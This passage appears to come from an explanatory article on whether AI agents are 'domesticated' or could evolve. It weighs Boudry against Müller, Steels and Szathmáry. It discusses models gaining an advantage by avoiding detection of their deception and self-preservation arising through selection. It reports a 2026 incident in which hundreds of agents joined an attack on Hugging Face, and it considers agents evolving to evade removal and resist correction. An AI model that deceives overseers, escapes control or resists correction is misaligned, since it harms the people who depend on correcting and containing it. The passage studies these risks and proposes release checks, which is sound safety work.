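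Boudry also denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. He argues that deception helps an animal survive or reproduce, whereas fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that developers retrain models they catch deceiving people. If getting caught makes a model less likely to have successors, avoiding detection is an advantage. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and better tests would weaken it.

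On precaution, he objects that blocking a technology also does harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which is close to the other side's central proposal.

### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides largely agree on the facts. Both accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for evolution when people do the copying, and neither claims that these systems are already evolving in the wild. So the dispute is not mainly about what counts as reproduction.

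Their main disagreement is about who selects when many people have different aims. Boudry still calls this breeding, since someone wanted each result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call it something close to an ecosystem, because no one controls the whole. "Domesticated" here combines the claim that people control the copying with the claim that they choose the traits that spread. One can be true without the other, as in the token market, where people controlled the copying but did not choose the traits that spread.

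They also differ on how quickly dangerous traits could evolve. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to be programmed or would need thousands of generations of blind selection. A thousand generations would take about six weeks at an hour each, as in Palisade's tests, or about eight years at three days each. Some selfish traits need far fewer generations. Tierra's parasites did, but they required only a single flipped bit. Nobody knows how many changes it would take to make a language-model agent reliably protect itself.

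### From copying and improving to evolving

An agent that can copy and improve itself will not necessarily evolve. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers could evolve into humanity's successors only if they copied themselves without human help and kept getting better at copying themselves.

An inherited improvement affects evolution only if it changes how many copies of an agent there are. Suppose an agent becomes better at answering customers' questions and its copies inherit the change. If customers prefer the improved agent and its owner installs more of them, people are still doing the selecting. If the agent spreads by itself, answering well may be a disadvantage, because a rival that spends all its computing time on copying will multiply faster.

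Selection may also stop change, as it did when exact copiers took over some of Hintze's populations. Efforts to remove the agents could instead favor variation, because a countermeasure that works against one copy works against every identical copy, and only a population with some variation is likely to contain survivors.

Self-copying and self-improvement make evolution possible, but not certain. Evolution also requires inherited changes that affect copying, and lineages that last long enough for selection to act.

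### Evidence that could settle the dispute

AI agents can escape from a sandbox without evolving. A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as proof that AI was no longer domesticated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. This was a serious loss of control, but it would have counted as evolution only if the agents' copies had inherited differences and spread at different rates because of them.

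The clearest evidence for Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view would be a population of agents running on computers where nobody had installed them, in which the variants best at avoiding removal became more common. Evidence from inside AI companies could also support it, for example if models selected for greater ability became steadily harder to correct despite their developers' efforts.

Boudry's view would gain support if escaped agents kept dying out once people cut off their computing resources, or if their copies stayed identical. It would also gain support if models became much more capable without becoming harder to correct, or if the many versions that users adapt developed in different directions instead of converging on evasive behaviour.

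Much of this would be hard to see without records of which agent descended from which. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep such records for prompts, memories, tools and modified weights. They would also have developers check five things before releasing an agent:

- whether it can create copies of itself or start new instances;
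- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- what produces those changes;
- what makes some versions more successful than others;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.
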